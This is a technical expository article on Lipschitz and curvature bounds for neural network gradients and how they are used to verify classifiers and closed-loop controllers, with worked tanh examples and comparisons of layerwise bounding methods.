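# Lipschitz bounds on neural network gradients for verifying controllers and classifiers in safety-critical systems

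## What gradient bounds are and what verification asks

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Engineers usually run a network on a large set of test inputs and count the mistakes, but this checks only finitely many points, and a safety claim must hold for the whole region. Such a claim might be that no sensor reading in a given range makes the controller steer into an obstacle. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) observe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so it can't be checked point by point, and that a network that scores well on a large sample may still fail in new situations or under deliberate attack.

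A neural network's gradient describes how its output responds to a small change in input. A Lipschitz bound on the gradient limits how fast the gradient itself can change as the input changes. With such a bound, the output and gradient at one computed point limit what the output can be at any untested point nearby, so a finite number of computations can settle a claim about infinitely many inputs. Researchers have used such bounds to certify image classifiers and to prove the stability of simulated pendulums, carts and quadrotors.

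### Networks as classifiers and controllers

A feedforward network passes its input $x$ through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry:

$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad z_0 = x.$$

Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification, so the network is a fixed function $f$ from input vectors to output vectors. Common activations include ReLU (the rectified linear unit), $\max(0,z)$; tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1; the sigmoid, a similar curve from 0 to 1; and softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

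A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the margin over a rival class $i$ is $f_y(x) - f_i(x)$, and the classification is right as long as every margin is positive. The usual robustness claim is that the margins stay positive for every $x'$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. This matters because attackers can often find a tiny perturbation that changes the predicted class.

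A controller takes the state of a physical system as its input and returns a command. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained controllers of this sort for six simulated systems, among them an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor confined to a plane. If $x$ is the state (for the pendulum, its angle and angular speed) and $\pi(x)$ the command, the state changes at the rate

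$$\dot{x} = F(x, \pi(x)) + G\,d(t,x),$$

where $F$ describes the physics, $d$ is an unknown disturbance of limited size, and the matrix $G$ determines which parts of the state it pushes on. Controller and physical system form a closed loop: the command alters the state, and the altered state is the controller's next input. A harmless-looking error can therefore build up over time, and a proof about the network's output alone does not settle whether the system is safe. Liu and colleagues leave closed loops out of their survey, but much of the work on gradient bounds is about them.

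In both uses, the verifier is given a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of acceptable outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, and has to show that $x \in \mathcal{X}$ implies $f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, write this requirement as $J(f(x)) \le 0$ for all $x \in \mathcal{X}$, where $J$ measures violation. This holds exactly when the maximum of $J(f(x))$ over $\mathcal{X}$ is zero or less. For a classifier, $J$ can be the highest score among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's score. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes one family of methods as running the network on an infinite set of inputs at once.

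Training a network on the safety condition itself does not guarantee that the condition holds between the training samples. Wei and colleagues trained on finitely many sampled states, so they added some slack to the conditions and then ran a separate verification over the whole region. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) addresses the same problem in power supplies for electric railways, where stability requires a certain derivative to be negative throughout a region. The derivative could be negative at every point of a mesh and still rise above zero between points, so the method requires it to lie below a stricter threshold at each point. That threshold depends on a Lipschitz constant, which the method estimates, so the argument is a proof only if the estimate is not too small.

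### The gradient and its speed limit

For a network with a single output, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input coordinate. It points in the direction where the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and the Jacobian is the matrix with these gradients as its rows. The Hessian of a single-output function is the square matrix of its second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes with the input.

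The Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and the gradient-Lipschitz constant $L_{\nabla f}$ are the smallest numbers for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L_f\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le L_{\nabla f}\,\|x-y\|$$

hold for all inputs $x$ and $y$. With several outputs, the Jacobian takes the gradient's place. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the second number the curvature constant. The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length, or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Other norms also work and give other numbers.

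The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that $L_f$ equals the largest gradient norm on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Similarly, if the Hessian exists everywhere, $L_{\nabla f}$ equals the largest Hessian norm.

In practice nobody knows these constants exactly for a large network, so verifiers use upper bounds computed layer by layer. A bound that is too large is still valid but less useful. For example, Luo and colleagues found that an earlier paper gave the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, when the exact value is 1/4. The error made no certificate false, but a method that multiplies the constants of successive layers would overstate the product by a factor of about a thousand after five sigmoid layers.

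The function $f(x) = \tanh x$, a network with one input and one unit, illustrates all of this. Its slope, $1-\tanh^2 x$, peaks at 1 at the origin, so $L_f = 1$. Far from the origin the curve is almost flat; at $x=2$ the slope is only 0.07. The slope changes fastest near $x = \pm 0.66$, where the second derivative has magnitude $4/(3\sqrt{3})$, about 0.77. This is the function's $L_{\nabla f}$, and Sharifi and Fazlyab use the same value for tanh.

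Both numbers are worst cases over the whole line, so they are far too pessimistic for someone interested only in inputs near 2. A local bound is tighter because it considers only pairs of inputs inside a chosen region. An anchored bound, which Entesari and colleagues introduced, instead fixes one input of the pair and lets the other vary freely. The two restrictions can also be combined. The values for tanh below are rounded up so that they remain valid upper bounds.

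| Bound for tanh | On the output ($L_f$) | On the gradient ($L_{\nabla f}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 | 0.770 |
| Local, on the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.181 | 0.328 |
| Anchored at 2, other input anywhere | 0.582 | 0.498 |
| Anchored at 2, other input between 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.118 | 0.221 |

The anchored constant is 0.582 because the steepest chord from the point on the curve at $x=2$ has that slope. This chord is tangent to the curve near $x=-0.77$.

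An anchored bound works well for certifying a single image, because every comparison is between that image and another input. A controller that has to work over a range of states has no single reference point, so a local bound is the natural choice. Self-attention, the core mechanism of transformers, is Lipschitz on any bounded region, but its constant grows with the size of the input. Luo and colleagues note that it has no global bound for arbitrary inputs, so any bound must be restricted to a region.

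### Corners

None of this works if the gradient jumps, because then no finite $L_{\nabla f}$ exists. ReLU, for example, has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs. Its output never changes faster than its input, so $L_f = 1$. But its slopes at $-h$ and $h$ differ by 1 over a distance of $2h$, and the ratio $1/(2h)$ grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) also notes that ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, while its derivative is a step function and is not Lipschitz.

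A ReLU network inherits these corners. It is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the borders. The weights can cancel the corners, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, but this can't be relied on. Gradient bounds therefore suit smooth networks, whose activations have Lipschitz derivatives, such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus. For a ReLU network, a verifier can still use output bounds that depend only on $L_f$.

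ReLU has the compensating advantage that its pieces are linear, so one can translate the verification question into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem that solvers can settle exactly given enough time. Sharifi and Fazlyab describe the verification literature as heavily skewed towards ReLU for this sort of reason, with methods that are inapplicable or inefficient for tanh and sigmoid. The choice of activation therefore partly determines which proofs are available later, but it can differ between networks in the same system. For example, Wei and colleagues required the network that certifies stability to have three continuous derivatives, but required the controller only to be continuous.

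The exponential linear unit, or ELU, falls between the two cases. It equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $\alpha(e^z-1)$ otherwise, where $\alpha$ is a positive parameter. Entesari and colleagues cite it as a function whose first derivative is Lipschitz but whose second derivative does not exist at zero, so their Jacobian-based method applies where Hessian-based methods fail. This is true for $\alpha=1$, because the slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero while the second derivative drops from 1 to 0. For any other $\alpha$, the slope jumps from $\alpha$ to 1 at zero, a discontinuity like ReLU's, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains. Whether a gradient bound applies to an ELU network therefore depends on $\alpha$. *Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units* (2017) proposed a variant, CELU, that removes the jump for every $\alpha$.

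### Inputs, not weights

Research on training also uses the phrase "Lipschitz constant of the gradient", but there it refers to the gradient of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. This constant governs how large a step the training algorithm can safely take and how fast it converges. *Local Lipschitz Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Herrera, Krach and Teichmann, 2020) computes constants of this type and uses them to set step sizes. It shows that no global bound exists unless the size of the weights is limited, and that in the worst case the constants grow exponentially with the number of layers. These constants give no certificate about inputs, because verification holds the weights fixed and varies the input. From here on, "gradient" means the gradient with respect to the input.

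### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it always eventually produces either a proof or a counterexample. Authors agree that certificates must be true, but they classify false alarms differently. Liu and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if it reports a violation where there is none. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call such a verifier unsound because they also require counterexamples to be genuine.

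An incomplete verifier can still be sound. For example, the claim that $x-\tanh x \ge -0.1$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1 is true because $\tanh x$ never exceeds $x$ there. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way of bounding a function over a region, puts $x$ between 0 and 1 and $\tanh x$ between 0 and 0.762, then subtracts as if the two could vary independently. The resulting lower bound of −0.762 neither proves nor refutes the claim, so a sound verifier relying on this bound would return "unknown".

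Branch and bound addresses this by splitting the region into smaller boxes and bounding the function on each. Halving the interval raises the lower bounds to −0.462 and −0.262, which are still too low. Every box passes once the boxes are 0.1 wide. Most of this splitting is needed because the method ignores the slope of $x-\tanh x$, which is never negative.

Boetius and colleagues give bisection with interval arithmetic as an example of a complete algorithm, but it is complete only for claims that hold with some slack. The claim $x-\tanh x \ge 0$ is also true, but it holds with equality at $x=0$, so the box that touches zero stays inconclusive however small it gets, and the algorithm never stops. ReLU networks avoid this problem because they have finitely many linear pieces, which a verifier can check one by one. For smooth networks, a slightly weaker guarantee is realistic, and Sharifi and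 Fazlyab accordingly promise verification to any positive tolerance the user chooses.

Of the two properties, practitioners value soundness far more. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field's annual contest scores its tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. The organisers generally don't know the true answer in advance, and when tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that produces it.

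## How a gradient bound extends one computed point to a region

Interval arithmetic needed ten boxes to prove that $x-\tanh x \ge -0.1$ between 0 and 1, because it did not use the slope. A verifier that computes the slope at the centre of each box, and bounds how fast the slope can change, needs only two.

Let $f$ now stand for the whole violation measure, previously written $J(f(x))$, so that the safety claim is $f \le 0$ throughout a region. The verifier evaluates $f$ at one point $x$ and needs an upper bound on $f(x+\delta)$ for every displacement $\delta$ that keeps $x+\delta$ inside the region. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) arranges three such bounds in a hierarchy. The value bound uses only $f(x)$, the gradient bound adds $\nabla f(x)$, and the Hessian bound adds $\nabla^2 f(x)$.

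### Deriving the three bounds

The value bound follows at once from the definition of the Lipschitz constant:

$$f(x+\delta) \le f(x) + L_f\|\delta\|.$$

It allows for $f$ rising at its maximum rate in every direction, even if $f$ is nearly flat at $x$.

For the gradient bound, move from $x$ to $x+\delta$ in a straight line. After a fraction $t$ of the journey, $f$ is changing at the rate $\nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta$. Adding up these changes gives

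$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \int_0^1 \big(\nabla f(x+t\delta)-\nabla f(x)\big)\cdot\delta\,dt.$$

The integral is the error from treating the gradient as constant. At fraction $t$ the distance from $x$ is $t\|\delta\|$, so the gradient has changed by at most $L_{\nabla f}\,t\|\delta\|$, and the integrand is at most $L_{\nabla f}\,t\|\delta\|^2$. The integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 is ½, so

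$$f(x+\delta) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla f}\|\delta\|^2.$$

The bound needs only a constant anchored at $x$, and Entesari and colleagues state it that way. A local constant also works if the whole line segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$ stays inside the region where the constant holds, as it does in a ball or a box. Changing the sign of the last term gives a lower bound on $f(x+\delta)$.

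The Hessian bound repeats the argument one derivative higher, with a constant $L_{\nabla^2 f}$ that limits how fast the Hessian can change. Kumar and Bajaj (2026), in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, integrate twice. The first integration shows that a linear prediction of the gradient is wrong by at most $\tfrac12 L_{\nabla^2 f}\|\delta\|^2$. Integrating that error in turn gives

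$$f(x+\delta) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2 f(x)\,\delta + \tfrac16 L_{\nabla^2 f}\|\delta\|^3.$$

These bounds also apply to functions other than neural networks, and only the methods for obtaining $L_{\nabla f}$ and $L_{\nabla^2 f}$ are specific to networks. Kumar and Bajaj work on general optimisation and credit Nesterov and Polyak with an earlier use of the cubic term. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) builds search algorithms on the same two constants.

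These formulas are proofs because they include the remainder term. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) also gives a simplified formula, which it calls an approximation, that uses only the curvature at $x$. This approximation can't certify anything because the curvature may be much larger a short distance away.

### Which bound is tightest

Suppose the region is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The value bound is then at most $f(x)+L_f\varepsilon$. The gradient bound is largest when $\delta$ has full length and points along the gradient, which maximises both of its terms at once:

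$$f(x) + \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla f}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

The Hessian bound generally has no such closed form, because the direction of steepest rise and the direction of greatest curvature can differ. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore maximise each term separately and accept a looser result:

$$f(x) + \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\lambda_+\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac16 L_{\nabla^2 f}\,\varepsilon^3.$$

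Here $\lambda_+$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at $x$, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. It measures the greatest upward curvature at $x$ in any direction.

Comparing these expressions shows when the extra information helps. The gradient bound is at least as tight as the value bound when

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2\,(L_f-\|\nabla f(x)\|)}{L_{\nabla f}},$$

and the closed-form Hessian bound is at least as tight as the gradient bound when

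$$\varepsilon \le \frac{3\,(L_{\nabla f}-\lambda_+)}{L_{\nabla^2 f}}.$$

Neither threshold can be negative, because $L_f$ is at least as large as any gradient norm and $L_{\nabla f}$ is at least as large as any eigenvalue of the Hessian. Derivatives therefore help on small regions, and they help most where the gradient norm at $x$ is much smaller than $L_f$. If $f$ is steepest at $x$, the first threshold is zero and the gradient at $x$ does not help.

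In the tanh example, the violation function is $f(x)=\tanh x - x - 0.1$, with global constants $L_f=1$, $L_{\nabla f}\approx 0.770$ and $L_{\nabla^2 f}=2$. Its true maximum between 0 and 1 is −0.1. Expanding at the centre of each box gives these results, with the bounds rounded up:

| Method | Upper bound on $f$, whole interval as one box | Equal boxes needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.662 | 10 |
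| Value bound | 0.363 | 5 |
| Gradient bound | 0.066 | 2 |
| Hessian bound, terms maximised separately | 0.011 | 2 |
| Hessian bound, maximised exactly | −0.080 | 1 |

The last two rows differ because the curve bends downward at the centre, and separate maximisation replaces that helpful negative curvature with zero. Kumar and Bajaj warn that crude bounds on the polynomial part can cancel the advantage of a higher-order expansion. This warning applies to the closed-form Hessian bound, because its remainder shrinks with $\varepsilon^3$ but its total overshoot generally shrinks only with $\varepsilon^2$. The gradient bound's overshoot shrinks at the same rate, but with a larger coefficient. Entesari and Fazlyab still kept the closed form, because tighter numerical methods gained little for the extra computation in their experiments.

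### How far a negative value stays negative

One can also turn the question around and ask how large the ball can be. If $f(x)$ is negative, the value bound keeps $f$ from becoming positive up to the distance $-f(x)/L_f$. The gradient bound does so until $\varepsilon$ reaches the positive root of

$$\tfrac12 L_{\nabla f}\,\varepsilon^2 + \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\varepsilon + f(x) = 0,$$

which is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{-\|\nabla f(x)\| + \sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 - 2L_{\nabla f}\,f(x)}}{L_{\nabla f}}.$$

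The left side of the equation increases with $\varepsilon$, so it can't reach zero at any smaller value. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived this radius for a single margin in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, and Entesari and colleagues later stated it for anchored constants. As $L_{\nabla f}$ approaches zero, the radius approaches $-f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, the distance at which a straight-line extrapolation of $f$ reaches zero.

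Take $f(x)=-1$, $\|\nabla f(x)\|=1$ and $L_f=4$. The value-only radius is 0.25 whatever the curvature. The gradient-based radius depends on $L_{\nabla f}$:

| $L_{\nabla f}$ | Gradient-based radius | Gradient bound is tighter up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 3 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 0.12 |

The two methods certify the same radius when $L_{\nabla f}=24$. Substituting $\varepsilon=0.25$ into the quadratic and solving for $L_{\nabla f}$ gives this value, $2(1-0.25)/0.25^2$. With $L_{\nabla f}=50$, the gradient bound is still tighter close to $x$, but beyond a distance of 0.12 it is looser than the value bound and reaches zero sooner, so it certifies a smaller region.

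A Hessian can extend the radius further. If $L_{\nabla f}=2$, $\lambda_+=0$ and $L_{\nabla^2 f}=6$, the condition becomes $\varepsilon+\varepsilon^3\le 1$, and the radius grows from 0.618 to 0.682.

If a constant is valid only within distance $R$ of $x$, the certificate has to stop at $R$ too. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, cap the value-only radius in this way, and Weng and colleagues cap the gradient-based one. Choosing $R$ involves a trade-off, since a larger region can contain more curvature. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, build the choice into the formula:

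$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \frac{-f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|+\tfrac12 R\,K_R}\right\},$$

where $K_R$ is the largest Hessian norm within distance $R$. If $K_R$ is 2 for every $R$, the best choice in the example is $R=0.618$, because $1/(1+0.618)=0.618$. This is the root of the quadratic again.

Weng and colleagues compared the two radii on a seven-layer tanh network that classifies small colour images. When the rival was the runner-up class, the gradient-based radius was larger for 82% of images. For a randomly chosen rival, it was larger for only 24%. This fits the tie condition, since the runner-up's score is closest to the winner's and short distances favour the gradient bound. But the tie condition can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was 46% for the least likely class, even though attacks aimed at that class had to change the image most. The radii are also only estimates,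 because Weng and colleagues obtained the constants by sampling. As Zhang and colleagues point out, sampling usually gives constants that are too small, and this makes the radii too large.

The lower bound on $f(x+\delta)$ has a use as well: it can prove that a violation exists. Moving along the gradient, $f$ must reach zero within the distance

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)\| - \sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + 2L_{\nabla f}\,f(x)}}{L_{\nabla f}},$$

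provided the quantity under the root is not negative. Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate. In the example it requires $L_{\nabla f}\le 0.5$. With $L_{\nabla f}=0.4$, there is no violation within 0.854 of $x$, and $f$ certainly reaches zero within 1.382. With $L_{\nabla f}=2$, the curvature could bend $f$ back down before it ever got to zero, so the formula gives no answer.

### Boxes

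Branch and bound works on boxes, so most verification needs these bounds for boxes rather than balls. Suppose a box centred at $x$ extends a distance $d_i$ either way along coordinate $i$. Its farthest points are its corners, at distance $r=\sqrt{d_1^2+\dots+d_n^2}$. In the gradient term, each coordinate can move independently to whichever end raises $f$. The bounds become

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value:}\quad & f(x) + L_f\,r\\
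\text{gradient:}\quad & f(x) + \sum_i d_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla f}\,r^2\\
\text{Hessian:}\quad & f(x) + \sum_i d_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| + \tfrac{n}{2}\mu_+ + \tfrac16 L_{\nabla^2 f}\,r^3
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mu_+$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if negative, of the Hessian after rescaling each coordinate by its $d_i$. The factor $n$ appears because Entesari and Fazlyab enclose the rescaled box in a ball of radius $\sqrt n$, which can be wasteful. Sharifi and Fazlyab show that the gradient formula wastes nothing in this step when the box is a cube: a single corner maximises both the linear and the quadratic term.

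In a cube with half-width $\varepsilon$, $r$ equals $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. With four inputs and the numbers from before, the value bound certifies a half-width of 0.125. With $L_{\nabla f}=2$, the gradient bound certifies 0.390 if the gradient points along one axis, and 0.309 if it is spread evenly over all four. The condition for the gradient bound to be at least as tight as the value bound changes to

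$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2\left(\sqrt n\,L_f-\sum_i|\partial f/\partial x_i(x)|\right)}{n\,L_{\nabla f}}.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has dimension $n = 3{,}072$, so moving from a ball to a cube multiplies the curvature term by 3,072 but the value bound's slope term by only about 55. The gradient bound is therefore tighter than the value bound only on much smaller cubes.

The expansion point need not be the centre. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that, under a mild condition on the curvature bounds, a small enough shift towards the corner where the gradient bound is highest never loosens the overall bound. The shift shrinks the remainder at that corner and increases it at the opposite one, where the bound can rise without exceeding the maximum. In the tanh example, expanding at 0.35 instead of 0.5 lowers the gradient bound over the whole interval from 0.066 to −0.024, so one box is enough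 even without a Hessian.

Maximising the Hessian bound exactly over a box is much harder in many dimensions, since optimising a general polynomial over a box is NP-hard. To compute lower bounds, Kumar and Bajaj propose enlarging the cubic coefficient until the minimum must lie at a corner, and then checking only the corners. However, their stated condition does not guarantee that the minimum lies at a corner. For the function $y^2$ between −1 and 1, expanded at 0, it permits the lower bound $y^2-0.1|y|^3$. Checking only the corners gives a minimum of 0.9, but the function is 0 at the centre, so a verifier that relied on this condition could certify something false.

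### Taking the best of the three

A verifier can compute all three bounds and use the smallest, because each one is at least as large as $f$ everywhere in the region. Entesari and Fazlyab do this with almost no extra computation, since the Hessian bound already requires nearly everything that the other two use. During branch and bound, the value bound may be tightest on large boxes and the derivative-based bounds on small ones.

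Combining the bounds can sometimes prove more than using any one of them alone. At distance $s$ from $x$, the slope is at most the smaller of $L_f$ and $\|\nabla f(x)\|+L_{\nabla f}\,s$. In the example with $L_{\nabla f}=50$, this limit grows from 1 to 4 over the first 0.06, so $f$ rises by at most 0.15 over that distance. After that, the slope is at most 4, and rising the remaining 0.85 to zero takes at least another 0.2125. Therefore $f$ stays negative up to a distance of 0.2725, compared with 0.25 and 0.181 from the separate bounds.

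A verifier can safely keep the smallest of several bounds only if all their constants are true upper bounds. If one constant is too small, its bound may be falsely low, and the verifier will keep that bound if it is the smallest. Adding a Hessian bound with an unreliable constant can therefore invalidate a certificate that would have been correct with the value bound alone.

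## Computing the bound for a whole network

The formulas so far assume the constants $L_f$, $L_{\nabla f}$ and $L_{\nabla^2 f}$ are known. For a trained network, a verifier must derive upper bounds on them from the weights, layer by layer. The main difficulty is keeping these bounds tight, because the slack in one layer multiplies the slack in the next.

### The Hessian as a sum over layers

Multiplying by weights and adding biases creates no curvature, so all of a network's curvature comes from its activations. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, turned this observation into an exact formula. Take a network with $N$ layers, the last of which has no activation. Let $u_k = W_k z_{k-1} + b_k$ be the vector that enters the activations of layer $k$, so that $z_k = \sigma(u_k)$, and let the output be $f = w\cdot z_{N-1}$ plus a constant. For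 a classifier's margin, $w$ is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. Then

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} B_k^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_k \odot \sigma''(u_k)\big)\,B_k .$$

Here $B_k$ is the Jacobian of $u_k$ with respect to the input, and $F_k$ is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to $z_k$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix.

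Each term is the contribution of one hidden layer. $B_k$ measures how strongly an input change reaches the units of that layer, $\sigma''$ measures how sharply each unit's activation curves, and $F_k$ measures how much each unit affects the output. Because $B_k$ appears twice, a layer's contribution grows with the square of the weights between the input and that layer.

With one hidden layer, which Singla and Feizi call a two-layer network, the sum has a single term:

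$$\nabla^2 f(x) = W^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(w \odot \sigma''(Wx+b)\big)\,W .$$

### A matrix bound and a norm bound

In the two-layer formula, $x$ appears only inside $\sigma''$. The Hessian is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per unit, none of which has a negative eigenvalue, and the weight of unit $i$ is $w_i\sigma''$. Raising any of these weights can only raise the curvature in every direction. Singla and Feizi therefore set every weight to its largest possible value, which gives a fixed matrix $P$, and then to its smallest, which gives a fixed matrix $Q$. For every input $x$ and direction $v$,

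$$v^\top Q\,v \le v^\top \nabla^2 f(x)\,v \le v^\top P\,v .$$

The largest eigenvalue of $P$ limits the upward curvature, the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ limits the downward curvature, and $L_{\nabla f}$ is at most the larger of the two magnitudes. A verifier that needs only an upper bound on $f$ can use the upward limit alone. This can help with softplus, whose second derivative lies between 0 and 0.25. If every entry of $w$ is negative there, $P$ is zero, and the linear extrapolation from any point is an upper bound on $f$.

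In deeper networks $B_k$ and $F_k$ also vary with $x$, so this construction no longer works. Singla and Feizi instead bound the size of each factor:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(x)\| \le h\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} r_k^2\,\max_j\,(S_k)_j ,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the largest magnitudes of $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$. The number $r_k$ bounds the norm of $B_k$, starting from $r_1=\|W_1\|$ and continuing with $r_k = g\,\|W_k\|\,r_{k-1}$. The vector $S_k$ bounds the entries of $F_k$. It starts from the output with $S_{N-1}=|w|$ and works backwards with $S_k = g\,S_{k+1}|W_{k+1}|$, where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. For tanh, $g=1$ and $h\approx 0.770$; for the sigmoid, $g = 0.25$ and $h\approx 0.096$.

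A small example shows the difference between the two bounds. Let $f(x) = w\cdot\tanh(Wx)$ with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=(3,\ 0.5).$$

The Hessian is diagonal, with entries $3\tanh''(x_1)$ and $0.5\times 2^2\tanh''(2x_2) = 2\tanh''(2x_2)$. The true $L_{\nabla f}$ is therefore $3\times 0.770 = 2.31$, and the matrix bound gives the same value. The norm recursion gives $0.770\times 2^2\times 3 = 9.24$, four times the true value, because it combines the largest input weight, which belongs to the second unit, with the largest output weight, which belongs to the first.

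The matrix bound is not exact in general, because it is computed as if every unit reached its worst curvature at the same input, and a real network may have no such input. But it keeps each unit's input and output weights together, so Singla and Feizi prefer it for two-layer networks and use the norm recursion only for deeper ones.

### Composing layers

Entesari and colleagues avoid the Hessian and work with the Jacobian directly. Suppose that $g$ is the first part of a network and $f$ the part that follows, and write $Df$ for the Jacobian of $f$ and $L_{Df}$ for its Lipschitz constant. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the composition at $x$ is $Df(g(x))\,Dg(x)$. Adding and subtracting one mixed term splits its change between $x$ and $y$ into two parts:

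$$Df(g(x))\,\big[Dg(x)-Dg(y)\big] \;+\; \big[Df(g(x))-Df(g(y))\big]\,Dg(y).$$

The left part is at most $L_f L_{Dg}\|x-y\|$. In the right part, $g(x)$ and $g(y)$ are at most $L_g\|x-y\|$ apart, and $Dg(y)$ has norm at most $L_g$. In the Euclidean norm this gives

$$L_{D(f\circ g)} \le L_f\,L_{Dg} + L_{Df}\,L_g^2 .$$

The algorithm applies this rule one layer at a time. Let $L_k$ bound the Lipschitz constant of the first $k$ layers and $D_k$ that of their Jacobian, starting from $L_0=1$ and $D_0=0$. If the next layer is $\ell$-Lipschitz and its Jacobian has constant $d$, then

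$$D_{k+1} = \ell\,D_k + d\,L_k^2 .$$

The value at the last layer, $D_N$, bounds the gradient-Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The rule works for any sequence of functions with Lipschitz Jacobians, including layers with several outputs and residual layers, which add their input to their output. Singla and Feizi note that their formula covers convolutions, because a convolution is also a matrix multiplication. Entesari and colleagues object that writing out the matrix would take too many computing resources, and their algorithm handles convolutional layers without it.

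The result depends on the layer constants $\ell$ and $d$. For a block $G\,\sigma(Wx)$, the simplest choice of $d$ is $h\,\|G\|\,\|W\|$ times the length of the longest row of $W$. The row length appears because it limits how much a single unit's input can change, and therefore how much the unit's slope can change. In the example this gives 9.37, slightly worse than the norm recursion.

A better method treats the Jacobian as a network in its own right. In the example,

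$$\nabla f(x) = W^\top\mathrm{diag}(w)\,\tanh'(Wx),$$

which is a network with one hidden layer whose activation is $\tanh'$. Its Lipschitz constant is the gradient-Lipschitz constant of $f$, so any method for bounding $L_f$ also bounds $L_{\nabla f}$. Multiplying the norms of the two matrices by 0.770 gives 4.62.

One such method is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose that a network computes $A\,\psi(Wx)$ and that the slope of $\psi$ always lies between $-s$ and $s$. LipSDP searches for a diagonal matrix $T$ with no negative entries and the smallest number $\rho$ such that $T - A^\top A$ and $\rho I - s^2 W^\top T W$ have no negative eigenvalues. Then $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant. To see why, let $\Delta x$ be a change of input and $\Delta\psi$ the resulting change in the activations. Each entry of $\Delta\psi$ is at most $s$ times the same entry of $W\Delta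 x$, so

$$\|A\,\Delta\psi\|^2 \le \Delta\psi^\top T\,\Delta\psi \le s^2\,(W\Delta x)^\top T\,(W\Delta x) \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

In the example, $T$ has diagonal entries 9 and 1, $\rho$ equals $9s^2$, and the bound is $3\times 0.770$, the true value again.

| Method | Bound on $L_{\nabla f}$ in the example |
|---|---|
| Compositional rule, simplest layer constant | 9.37 |
| Norm recursion | 9.24 |
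| Jacobian as a network, product of norms | 4.62 |
| Jacobian as a network, LipSDP | 2.31 |
| Matrix bound | 2.31 |

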